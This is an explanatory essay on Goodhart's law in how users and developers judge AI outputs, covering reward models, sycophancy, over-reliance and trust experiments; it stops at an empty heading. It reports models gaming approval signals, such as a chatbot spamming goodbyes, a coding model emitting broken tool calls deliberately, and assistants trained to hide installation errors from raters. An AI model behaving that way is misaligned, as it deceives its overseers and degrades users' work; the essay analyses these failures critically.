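# Judging AI by what is easy to check: Goodhart's law among users, and interfaces that counter it

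## What it means to optimise for what is easy to check

People who use chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems decide many times a day whether an output is good enough. The qualities they want, such as truth in a summary or sound design in a program, are often slow or difficult to verify, so they tend to go by what they can see in a few seconds, such as length, fluency, citations or a passing test. If users keep choosing outputs on those features, or companies train models on the users' choices, the features can improve while the quality that users wanted stays the same or drops. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after a remark about monetary policy.

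Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reliable summary of the research on a medical treatment. The answer is four pages long, with clear headings and twenty references. She skims it, thinks it looks like the work of someone who knows the literature, and accepts it without opening any of the references.

Her *goal* is what she wants from the output and would endorse after full and competent checking, which here is a summary that gets the studies right. The condition about checking separates what she wants from what happens to please her on a first reading. She went by *checkable proxies*, which are features that are easy to observe and that she treats as signs that the output meets her goal. Length, headings and references are also *surface cues*, meaning proxies in the presentation of an output. Some checkable proxies are not surface cues. For example, a programmer who sees tests pass has learned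 something about how the code behaves, although the tests may cover only a small part of what the code has to do.

It makes sense for her to rely on these cues. Reading twenty papers might take longer than writing the summary herself, and the cues used to be decent evidence, because a person who produced four orderly pages with twenty references had usually read at least some of the papers. A language model can produce the same pages without that reading, so it's unclear how reliable the cues still are.

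### Goodhart's law

In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart gives his own account of the law. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they increasingly adopted targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern, however dependable it has looked, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it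 for control purposes".

Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some later evidence is consistent with the law. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites work by Andersen on a range of developed economies, in which the measure each country targeted behaved differently from those it didn't target. Comparing targeted with untargeted measures is more informative than comparing a measure before and after it was targeted, since an oil shock should disturb targeted and untargeted measures alike.

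For AI outputs, the safer reading of Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes *less reliable* as a guide to a goal once people use it as the target. The best-known wording is stronger, and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, that is too strong, because a user who demands references and gets twenty real and relevant ones has optimised a proxy and benefited. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes formal work that tries to separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) addresses the harmful cases. It defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation makes the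 statistical relationship between the optimiser's goal and the proxy collapse, which can happen through at least four mechanisms.

Goodhart himself later applied the idea to machine learning. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who manipulate a predictive algorithm's inputs at some cost to themselves. With chatbots the roles are roughly reversed, since people do the judging and the machine's outputs change to suit their judgement.

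### How approval becomes a reward

*Approval* is a user's or rater's favourable judgement of an output, such as an acceptance, a thumbs-up, or a vote for one answer over another. The user with her summary has finished judging it once she approves it, but a company that trains models also treats her approval as data.

The main technique for using such data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to score well by human judgements. In the usual version, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training requires scoring far more answers than people could rate, so the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their marks. The language model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely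 and low-scoring kinds less likely.

In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says it would like to optimise for things like the factual accuracy of a claim. People have to check those carefully, so OpenAI uses a reward model's predictions as a proxy that is easier to obtain. It analyses what happens when training optimises too hard for that proxy, but sets aside the further problem that human preferences can themselves fail to measure what people care about.

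For the user with the twenty references, the difficulty that OpenAI set aside is the important one. If a reward model predicted its raters' scores perfectly, but the raters never opened a source, it would give an invented reference the same score as a real one. *Reward misspecification* means training a system on a reward that differs from what its designers or users want. A more accurate reward model only matches its raters' judgments more closely, and those judgments may still differ from what the designers or users want.

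It also matters whose approval a model is trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Their team at Meta trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. This makes the reward better reflect what real users like, but plausibly also their first impressions. The reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

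### Where the optimisation happens

A user optimises when she retries, edits her prompt or picks among several outputs, for example by generating four summaries and keeping the one that looks most thorough. OpenAI studies an automated form of picking called best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. Picking applies only weak pressure, because the amount of optimisation, meaning how far the chosen outputs drift from the model's ordinary ones, grows only with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could typically move a model some distance before performance on the true objective began to fall. Picking would need about 60,000 outputs to produce the same drift.

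A user who only picks among four drafts probably won't do herself much harm. Editing the prompt is riskier, because an instruction to add more references directly changes the cue she checks and may not change the summary's accuracy.

A developer optimises for users' approval by training models on it, or by releasing whichever candidate gets more of it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains the model behind its code suggestions on live user data, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. It reported that one model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. That may well make the product better, since unwanted suggestions get in the way. But the accept rate alone can't show whether the code is sound, because programmers can accept a suggestion before they know.

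Finally, the model learns whatever earns approval. Meta's users often left a heart, or Love reaction, at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a heavy weight in training, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model's replies included a goodbye turn after turn. Training had made goodbyes a way to earn the reward even without a pleasant conversation. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, though that score is also a proxy because it came from a separate reward model.

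Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to get away with when the training signal comes from live users, because a trick that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people with work to do, and each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. For example, Cursor used to discard training examples in which its coding model made invalid tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The model learned to emit broken calls deliberately, and Cursor noticed and changed the training. The argument seems right for failures that users see, such as a broken command, but an invented reference that nobody opens produces no bug report.

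An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows how these pressures combine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it in April 2025 because of the users' response, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, so we can't tell from the episode how much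 the clicks contributed. The episode is better evidence that user approval can mislead a company deciding what to launch, since the approval figures favoured a launch that OpenAI soon judged a mistake.

### Sycophancy and overreliance

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. A model can learn it from approval, but it can also learn habits that earn approval without agreeing with the user, such as padding its answers or saying goodbye too early. A model might also flatter users because its developer instructed it to, without any selection for approval.

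*Overreliance* means acting on an AI output that is wrong. It concerns a single decision and requires no optimisation, as when someone follows the first answer she gets and it is wrong. A user who has four correct summaries and keeps the longest and least useful has chosen against her own goal, but she hasn't relied on anything false. Both failures occur together when selection on surface cues makes wrong answers more convincing and people then act on them. Warnings to be careful may reduce overreliance, but if the company keeps training for approval, careful users face errors that are more persuasive.

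### An example with 100 answers

Approval figures can't show whether users are accepting correct outputs. Measuring that requires the *false positive rate*, the share of incorrect outputs that people accept as correct, and *discrimination*, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones.

Suppose that a user judges 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Someone then polishes all 100, with smoother prose and tidier layout, and changes none of the content. The figures are invented:

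| | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 (false positive rate) | 12 (30%) | 28 (70%) |
| Total approval, of 100 | 66 | 85 |
| Discrimination | 60 points | 25 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 67% |

Approval has risen by 19 answers, and 16 of the 19 are wrong. Correctness hasn't moved.

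Signal detection theory's measure d′ also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.1, so on this measure the user has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because d′ converts both acceptance rates to a normal scale before subtracting, it allows for the possibility that the user has merely become more generous, and that acceptance of right answers, already at 90%, had little room to rise.

Similar measurements work when the judge is an AI model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a "false-pass rate" to measure how far an automated judge has shifted towards rewarding form over outcome.

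A company that logs only approvals would see them rise from 66 to 85 and might reasonably take this for progress. Real progress could produce the same number. If the user were still as discerning as she was at the start, about 92 right answers in 100 would also have earned roughly 85 approvals. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out which answers were right.

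## Theory: why selecting on a visible measure loses what it leaves out

When a user selects harder on a measure that leaves something out, the outputs she picks may still improve, but by less than they seem to. In the worst cases, the quality she wants drops to nothing while the measure keeps rising. The result depends largely on the kind of error in the measure and on whether raising the measure uses up something the goal needs.

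### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the simplest kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. A user who generates ten summaries and keeps the most thorough-looking one will probably get one that is better than average but not as good as it looks. No choice of measure avoids this entirely, because every inexact measure has some noise.

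*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people learned to trust it. Two-page answers may well cover more than half-page answers. A user who concludes that longer is better and asks for thirty pages is far outside that range, and may get two pages of content padded out with repetition. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit.

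*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy directly, bypassing whatever used to connect it to the goal. A user who tells her chatbot to add more references does this, because the number of references rises whether or not the chatbot has read more. A teacher does the same when she raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything more.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to compare suppliers and trusts whichever recommendation cites the most web pages. A supplier who works this out can publish dozens of pages about itself for the chatbot to find. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "Cobra effects", where the incentive itself creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A model trained on approval fits this description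 fairly well, whether or not it has goals in any richer sense.

### Picking the best of ten

A numerical example illustrates the regressional case. Suppose the user sees only a score S = V + E, where V is the output's true quality and E is error. V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively. V therefore contributes only a fifth of the score's variance, and because both distributions are normal, the expected quality of an output is one fifth of its score.

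The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of ten outputs has an expected score of about 3.44. Dividing by five gives an expected quality of about 0.69.

| Outputs generated | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if she could see V |
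|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

When a user picks the highest-scoring output, its score overstates its quality by about 2.8 points if she picks from ten and by 4.5 if she picks from a hundred. If she trusts the scores, she will think she is making much more progress than she is. But quality never goes down as she generates more outputs. However many she generates, picking by score gets her about 45% of the gain that perfect checking would, which is a decent result if looking at a score takes seconds and checking takes hours.

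So with noise of this kind we should discount the score, but we can still select on it. Selection fails to help, or does harm, only when the error is of a different kind.

### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two random people have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Similarly, if the error in a score has a heavy tail and the quality doesn't, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error and carries almost no information about quality.

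They prove a version of this for a user who accepts only outputs that score above some threshold. If quality and error are independent, and the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the quality, then raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back to that of an unselected output. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed result, in which optimising eventually leaves expected quality no better, but also no worse, than not optimising.

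A small change to the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one output in a hundred contains something that adds 50 points to its score regardless of its quality, such as an invented quotation that exactly supports the user's view. When she picks from ten outputs, such flukes are rare, and the winner's expected quality drops only from 0.69 to about 0.62. When she picks from a hundred, there is a 63% chance of at least one fluke, and a fluke always wins. The winner's overall expected quality is about 0.49, so she does worse with a hundred outputs than with ten. If she generated thousands, the gain would slowly return, because she would be choosing among many outputs with the same 50-point bonus. With a truly heavy tail it wouldn't return, because larger samples would keep turning up larger flukes.

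The result matters for training because developers normally try to control Goodhart effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't guarantee a good result when the reward's error has a heavy tail. A model could give ordinary answers almost all the time and, very rarely, an answer that the reward model overrates by a huge amount. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no drift and no gain in usefulness.

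Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for such errors, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 passages that a chat model had written. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme rewards and found none that a model could usefully exploit. Producing the best string 1% of the time would add only two or three hundredths of a point to the average reward, while causing a large drift. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but the search may have missed rare flukes, and other developers' reward models may behave differently.

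The good result for light-tailed errors also depends on assuming that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think that real rewards violate this assumption. They give an example in which a proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and still fails. The same would happen with a user who judges excellent and terrible outputs perfectly but middling ones erratically. Nearly all her extreme scores would go to middling outputs, because only they can score far above their quality. Selecting harder would then stop helping, even though her judgements are right on average. Kwa and colleagues' best guess is that this kind of dependence also explains why reward models with light tails are still over-optimised in training experiments.

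### When the measured part competes with the rest

A measure can also fail when it contains no error. Suppose a developer divides ten units of effort between work that users can check, a, and work that they can't, b. The value of the result is √(ab), so both parts are necessary. An even split gives a value of 5. The value falls to about 4.9 when a is 6, 4 when a is 8, 3 when a is 9, and 0 when a is 10.

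Users in this example measure a perfectly, and if they reward it consistently, the developer ends up at 10 and 0. The first unit moved away from an even split lowers the product's value by only 0.1, while the last lowers it by 3, so someone who tried the policy for a while would see little wrong with it. If the developer had started at 2 and 8, rewarding the checkable part would have improved the product at first, from 4 to 5, which would have seemed to confirm that users were rewarding the right thing.

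Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests covered.

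Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the opponents, under certain assumptions. An employee divides his effort among several tasks. The employer sees signals of that effort with normally distributed noise, and pays a wage that is a linear function of the signals. The employee dislikes risk, and in the main case how burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total effort, not on how he divides it. The tasks therefore compete for his effort, and he puts it where it pays best. Any bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one, so the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it.

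A fixed wage makes sense only if the employee does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a language model is probably to train it less on approval and rely more on what it already does. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. By analogy, a software team might reward one coding model for passing tests and leave the design to a person, or to a model not trained on test results.

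How far the analogy holds depends on whether the visible and invisible parts compete. Adding headings takes a language model almost no extra work, so a tidier answer needn't be less accurate. In that case, selecting on headings makes them useless as a sign of accuracy without making answers less accurate. Competition is more plausible where something is scarce, such as a coding agent's running time, the length of an answer, or the developer's staff and training data.

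Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a broader result for machines. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and her utility rises continuously with each of them. She gives the machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers. Resources are limited, and the amount used rises continuously with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine then maximises the proxy.

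Under these assumptions, if the process settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest value. If some omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy covers, and get a higher score, so the score could not have been at its maximum. In the ten-unit example, this is the step from 9 and 1 to 10 and 0.

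The omitted attributes might be tolerable even at their minimum, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Loosely, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. If the condition holds, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising revenue and engagement raises total utility for a while, then lowers it. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair wouldn't solve the problem.

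The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It excludes any utility with a lower limit, yet proxies can fail in those cases too. (The value √(ab) never drops below zero, and the user in that example still loses everything.) It also doesn't guarantee a loss in any actual case, since an attribute's minimum may be high enough to prevent one. In Neth's example, we care about happiness and beauty equally, and our resources allow at most 3.32 of each, or 4.25 of one and none of the other. Optimising happiness alone gives us 4.25 happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if we started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain if we started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

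Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave us worse off than not optimising it at all. The condition is very plausible for AI answers, because most now contain a fair amount of truth and hardly anyone would prefer an answer with as little truth as possible, however well it read.

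These theorems describe the end of the process, and real users and developers stop before reaching it. The theorems don't establish how soon the loss comes, or that small omissions always end badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy, but the proof uses an artificially constructed one. When a proxy has to match human values closely, the paper's authors expect the most natural candidates to be well aligned.

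### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the person sees the outcome but measures only part of it. With AI agents, much of the work happens out of sight. A chatbot may read a dozen web pages that its user never opens, and the user still clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does with such ratings.

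They assume that a rater sees certain observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer whichever of two runs seems better under that belief. Training with unlimited comparisons of this kind produces the behaviour with the highest *apparent* value. Lang and colleagues define overestimation as the amount by which a run looks better than it was, and underestimation as the amount by which it looks worse. On average, then:

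apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour that training selects has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best behaviour, it must involve more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This is essentially their main theorem, which they prove for cases where the same events always produce the same observations.

The two possibilities correspond to two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the selected behaviour leads the rater to overestimate it more, so it looks better than the best behaviour does. In *overjustification*, the selected behaviour leads the rater to underestimate it less, but makes the work itself worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with her adviser. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but she spends the whole hour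 proving how much she did. The adviser learns more about her work, but the project suffers.

Their two software examples show that making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In both, an assistant has to install two packages, and the rater sees only a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress the error messages from a failed installation. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the failure. A trusting rater prefers this silence to an error message, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A suspicious rater assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the step, so training teaches the assistant to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read.

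Ratings can select for hidden errors in the same way that Meta's hearts selected for early goodbyes, so "deceptive" here doesn't imply intent. But the theory depends heavily on what raters believe about the model. If they knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Real raters are far from that, but they can learn. Someone who has found a hidden error will probably interpret the logs differently the next time they show none.

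Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for what raters don't see, using four small simulated cases and a reward-learning method that was given the rater's exact beliefs. The method found the best behaviour in three cases, one of which they attributed to luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the ratings held no information about how much the rater minded the suppression. A better algorithm can't recover that information, so someone has to look at more than the log.

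### "Get what we can measure"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if visible goals are easier to optimise than invisible ones, the effect could extend well beyond single answers. In the first of his two scenarios, machine learning increases our ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. He thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't involve a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

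*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates the reasoning that easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue than others, but that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they build. By this reasoning, as AI becomes more powerful, society's ability to pursue measurable goals improves faster than its ability to pursue others, and it keeps pursuing the measurable ones long after they stop matching what people want.

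The argument depends mostly on the second step, that machine learning widens the gap, and there is good reason to believe it. Training needs a score fairly soon. A company can run thousands of experiments to learn which replies make people renew a subscription, but it can't learn in the same way which replies leave people better off in ten years. A human adviser can't run that experiment either, but may care about the answer and use judgement. A training signal based on renewals includes neither that concern nor that judgement.

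The critique's author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but says that none of the three objections offered is decisive. One could also reply to Christiano that better AI should help people judge, for example by finding a flaw in a plan that they would have missed. That would narrow the gap, but people would still have to evaluate the AI's assessment, and if developers select assessors for being convincing, the original problem recurs with the assessors. Christiano's argument is a forecast about institutions over many years. It can help us predict where trouble will arise, but not measure how much of it today's users already have.

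### The case for proxies

Users can often check the thing they want, though much of the theory above assumes they can't. Checking tends to be easier than producing. Confirming that a completed sudoku obeys the rules takes a moment, while solving one takes much longer. If this were generally true of AI outputs, users could let the machine do the hard part and verify the result, and surface cues would hardly matter.

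Checking an AI's output is easier than producing it for some outputs and some kinds of error. Finding one fault is usually easy when there are many, but establishing that there are none can take more effort than doing the work oneself. A user with a medical summary can find out in a minute whether a reference exists. To find out whether the summary has left out an important trial, she would have to know the literature, which she was trying to avoid having to learn. Similarly, a programmer can run a function on an example far more easily than he can rule out a security hole.

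A quick check is more likely to expose a very bad answer than a slightly bad one. Suppose she opens three of the twenty references at random. If ten of the twenty are invented, she has an 89% chance of catching at least one. If two are invented, her chance is only 28%, and she would have to open ten references to raise it to 76%.

Checking is sometimes more trouble than it is worth. Neth's paper argues against optimising proxies, but it also gives a rule for when to use one. The proxy loss is the best achievable result minus the result of optimising the proxy, and measuring the real goal is worthwhile only if it uses up less value than the proxy loss. In the ten-unit example, the loss is 5 if the developer goes all the way to 10 and 0. If the developer stops at 8 and 2, the loss is only 1, so users who would have to give up 2 units of value to check the hidden part are better off not checking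 it.

Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, objects to simplified metrics because they distort the values of people who adopt them. A user who has come to think of a good summary as one with many references might not notice what she has lost. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but he points out that a proxy leaves things out by definition, so distortion alone can't show that using a proxy is a mistake. We also need to know what happens when people act on the proxy and what they would have done without it.

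Users can also combine proxies with checking, with little effort. Suppose the earlier user, who has ten outputs and a score that is four-fifths noise, uses the score only to find the top two, then checks both fully and keeps the better one. The expected quality of her choice rises from 0.69 to about 1.1, roughly what she would get by scoring a hundred outputs and checking none. This seems to me the best defence of proxies, because they work well for deciding which outputs to check.

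### When a proxy is safe to use

A proxy works better when it is hard to produce without achieving the goal. A program that gives the right result on an example the developer has never seen must solve at least some of the actual problem, whereas a reference list requires only plausible names and titles. This difficulty protects against causal and adversarial Goodhart, but the protection can weaken over time, as it did for references.

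The amount of optimisation matters as much as the choice of proxy, and picking among a few drafts involves far less of it than training does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews research in which limiting optimisation is a common proposal. Capping the score also helps, because it prevents a single fluke from outweighing everything else. A thumbs-up is capped, since each user can give an answer only one. Kwa and colleagues warn that caps can do damage where the real stakes are extreme. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for losing a fortune than for losing a little.

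If the visible and hidden qualities compete, the hidden ones need protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a suitable proxy is safe when the machine keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. They also show that a person can get steady improvement by repeatedly changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided that the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Neth finds both remedies hard to apply, because holding an attribute constant or knowing how much it matters requires measuring it, and someone who could measure it wouldn't have needed a proxy.

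His own suggestion is to use the best proxy available, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This is less demanding because it requires knowing only the direction of change, not having a precise measure of the goal. A developer could find that direction by paying experts to check a small random sample of outputs in full. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest mixing a few expensive complete evaluations with many cheap partial ones. The sample has to be random because a model could otherwise learn to do well only on the kinds of output that the experts inspect.

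It can be hard to tell in time whether selection is improving or worsening the qualities that the measure leaves out. A weakness in a program's design may cause no trouble until someone tries to extend the program a year later, and by then the AI developer may have trained several new models on the approval the program received.

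## Controlled experiments: the cues people use to judge AI answers

Selecting on surface cues can do harm only if people judge answers by those cues. Experiments can test whether they do by showing randomly assigned groups the same content with different links, colours or wording. If the groups judge it differently, the presentation must be the cause.

### Why an easy feature stands in for a difficult one

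*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) describes *attribute substitution*, in which people answer an easier question in place of a difficult one, often without noticing. One of its examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students who had just counted their dates used the count to judge their happiness.

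On this account, people substitute one quality for another when the one they want to judge is hard to assess, a related one comes to mind easily, and they don't correct themselves. All three conditions apply to the user who accepted the medical summary because of its headings and references.

*Surrogation* is a related idea from research on management accounting. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term for managers who lose sight of a strategic aim and act as though the measure of it were the aim. They found less surrogation among managers paid on several measures of the same aim than among those paid on one. A user who substitutes still wants an accurate summary and would be annoyed to learn that the references are fake. A user who surrogates might mind less, because her values have shifted in the way Nguyen warns about.

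*Evaluability* is how easily people can judge a feature on its own. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from people who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
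| Average offer from people who saw both | $19 | $27 |

People who saw only one dictionary judged it by the condition of its cover, because a torn cover is easy to recognize as a flaw, while few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People who saw both dictionaries could compare the number of entries and judged by that instead.

Someone who asks a chatbot one question and gets one answer is like the people who saw one dictionary. She can judge the prose and layout without a comparison, but she can't easily tell whether the answer covers most of the important trials or only a few. A second answer might reveal a gap by mentioning a trial that the first left out. But comparison also makes it easier to see which answer is longer or has more references, so it doesn't always favour the important feature.

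### Links to sources

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several cues in one experiment. They showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI search had written in January 2024 to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same text, but in a randomly assigned presentation. Some saw the plain answer. Others saw it with clickable links, coloured highlighting, or a line on how many users had found such answers helpful. Another group first read an explanation of how AI search works. A final group saw the answer laid out as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written it.

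After each answer, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. People also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

| What people saw | Compared with | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
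| Links to sources | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link among the links | All links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting of either kind | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Highlighting of doubtful claims only | Highlighting of doubtful and supported claims | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| "5–35% of users found this helpful" | "65–95% of users found this helpful" | −0.21 | −0.29 |
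| Explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Ordinary search layout, "not AI" | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The gain in trust from links is small, less than a tenth of the usual spread between ratings. It is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis, because that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent. In a stricter check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. For links, it did so in 3% of the reshuffles, so links probably do raise trust a little. For the ordinary search layout, the figure was 27%, which leaves little reason to think that people trusted the text more when they believed that AI hadn't written it. There is better evidence that they were more willing to share it, since chance produced a difference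 that large in about 2% of the reshuffles.

Li and Aral drew the helpfulness percentages at random, so the percentages carried no information about the answers, but they still had a larger effect than the links.

To test whether link quality affected trust, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. On five questions the replacement was broken, and on two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust hardly changed, and the estimate is precise enough to make a drop of much more than 0.05 unlikely. They also looked at people whose first answer contained a bad link, because people clicked more and spent longer on the first answer than on later ones. These people showed no clear loss of trust either, though this comparison is much less precise.

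Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, because they changed only one link per answer. An answer that was wrong by accident comes closer to supporting their conclusion. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which fight *deflation*, and it cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because no valid version of it existed. But they found that links significantly raised trust in it, as they did for only two of the other eight questions. This is only one example of a link adding to people's trust in a mistake that the link itself could have exposed.

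Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. How often people used AI made no significant difference, so experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have made people less responsive to links.

### When the links are random

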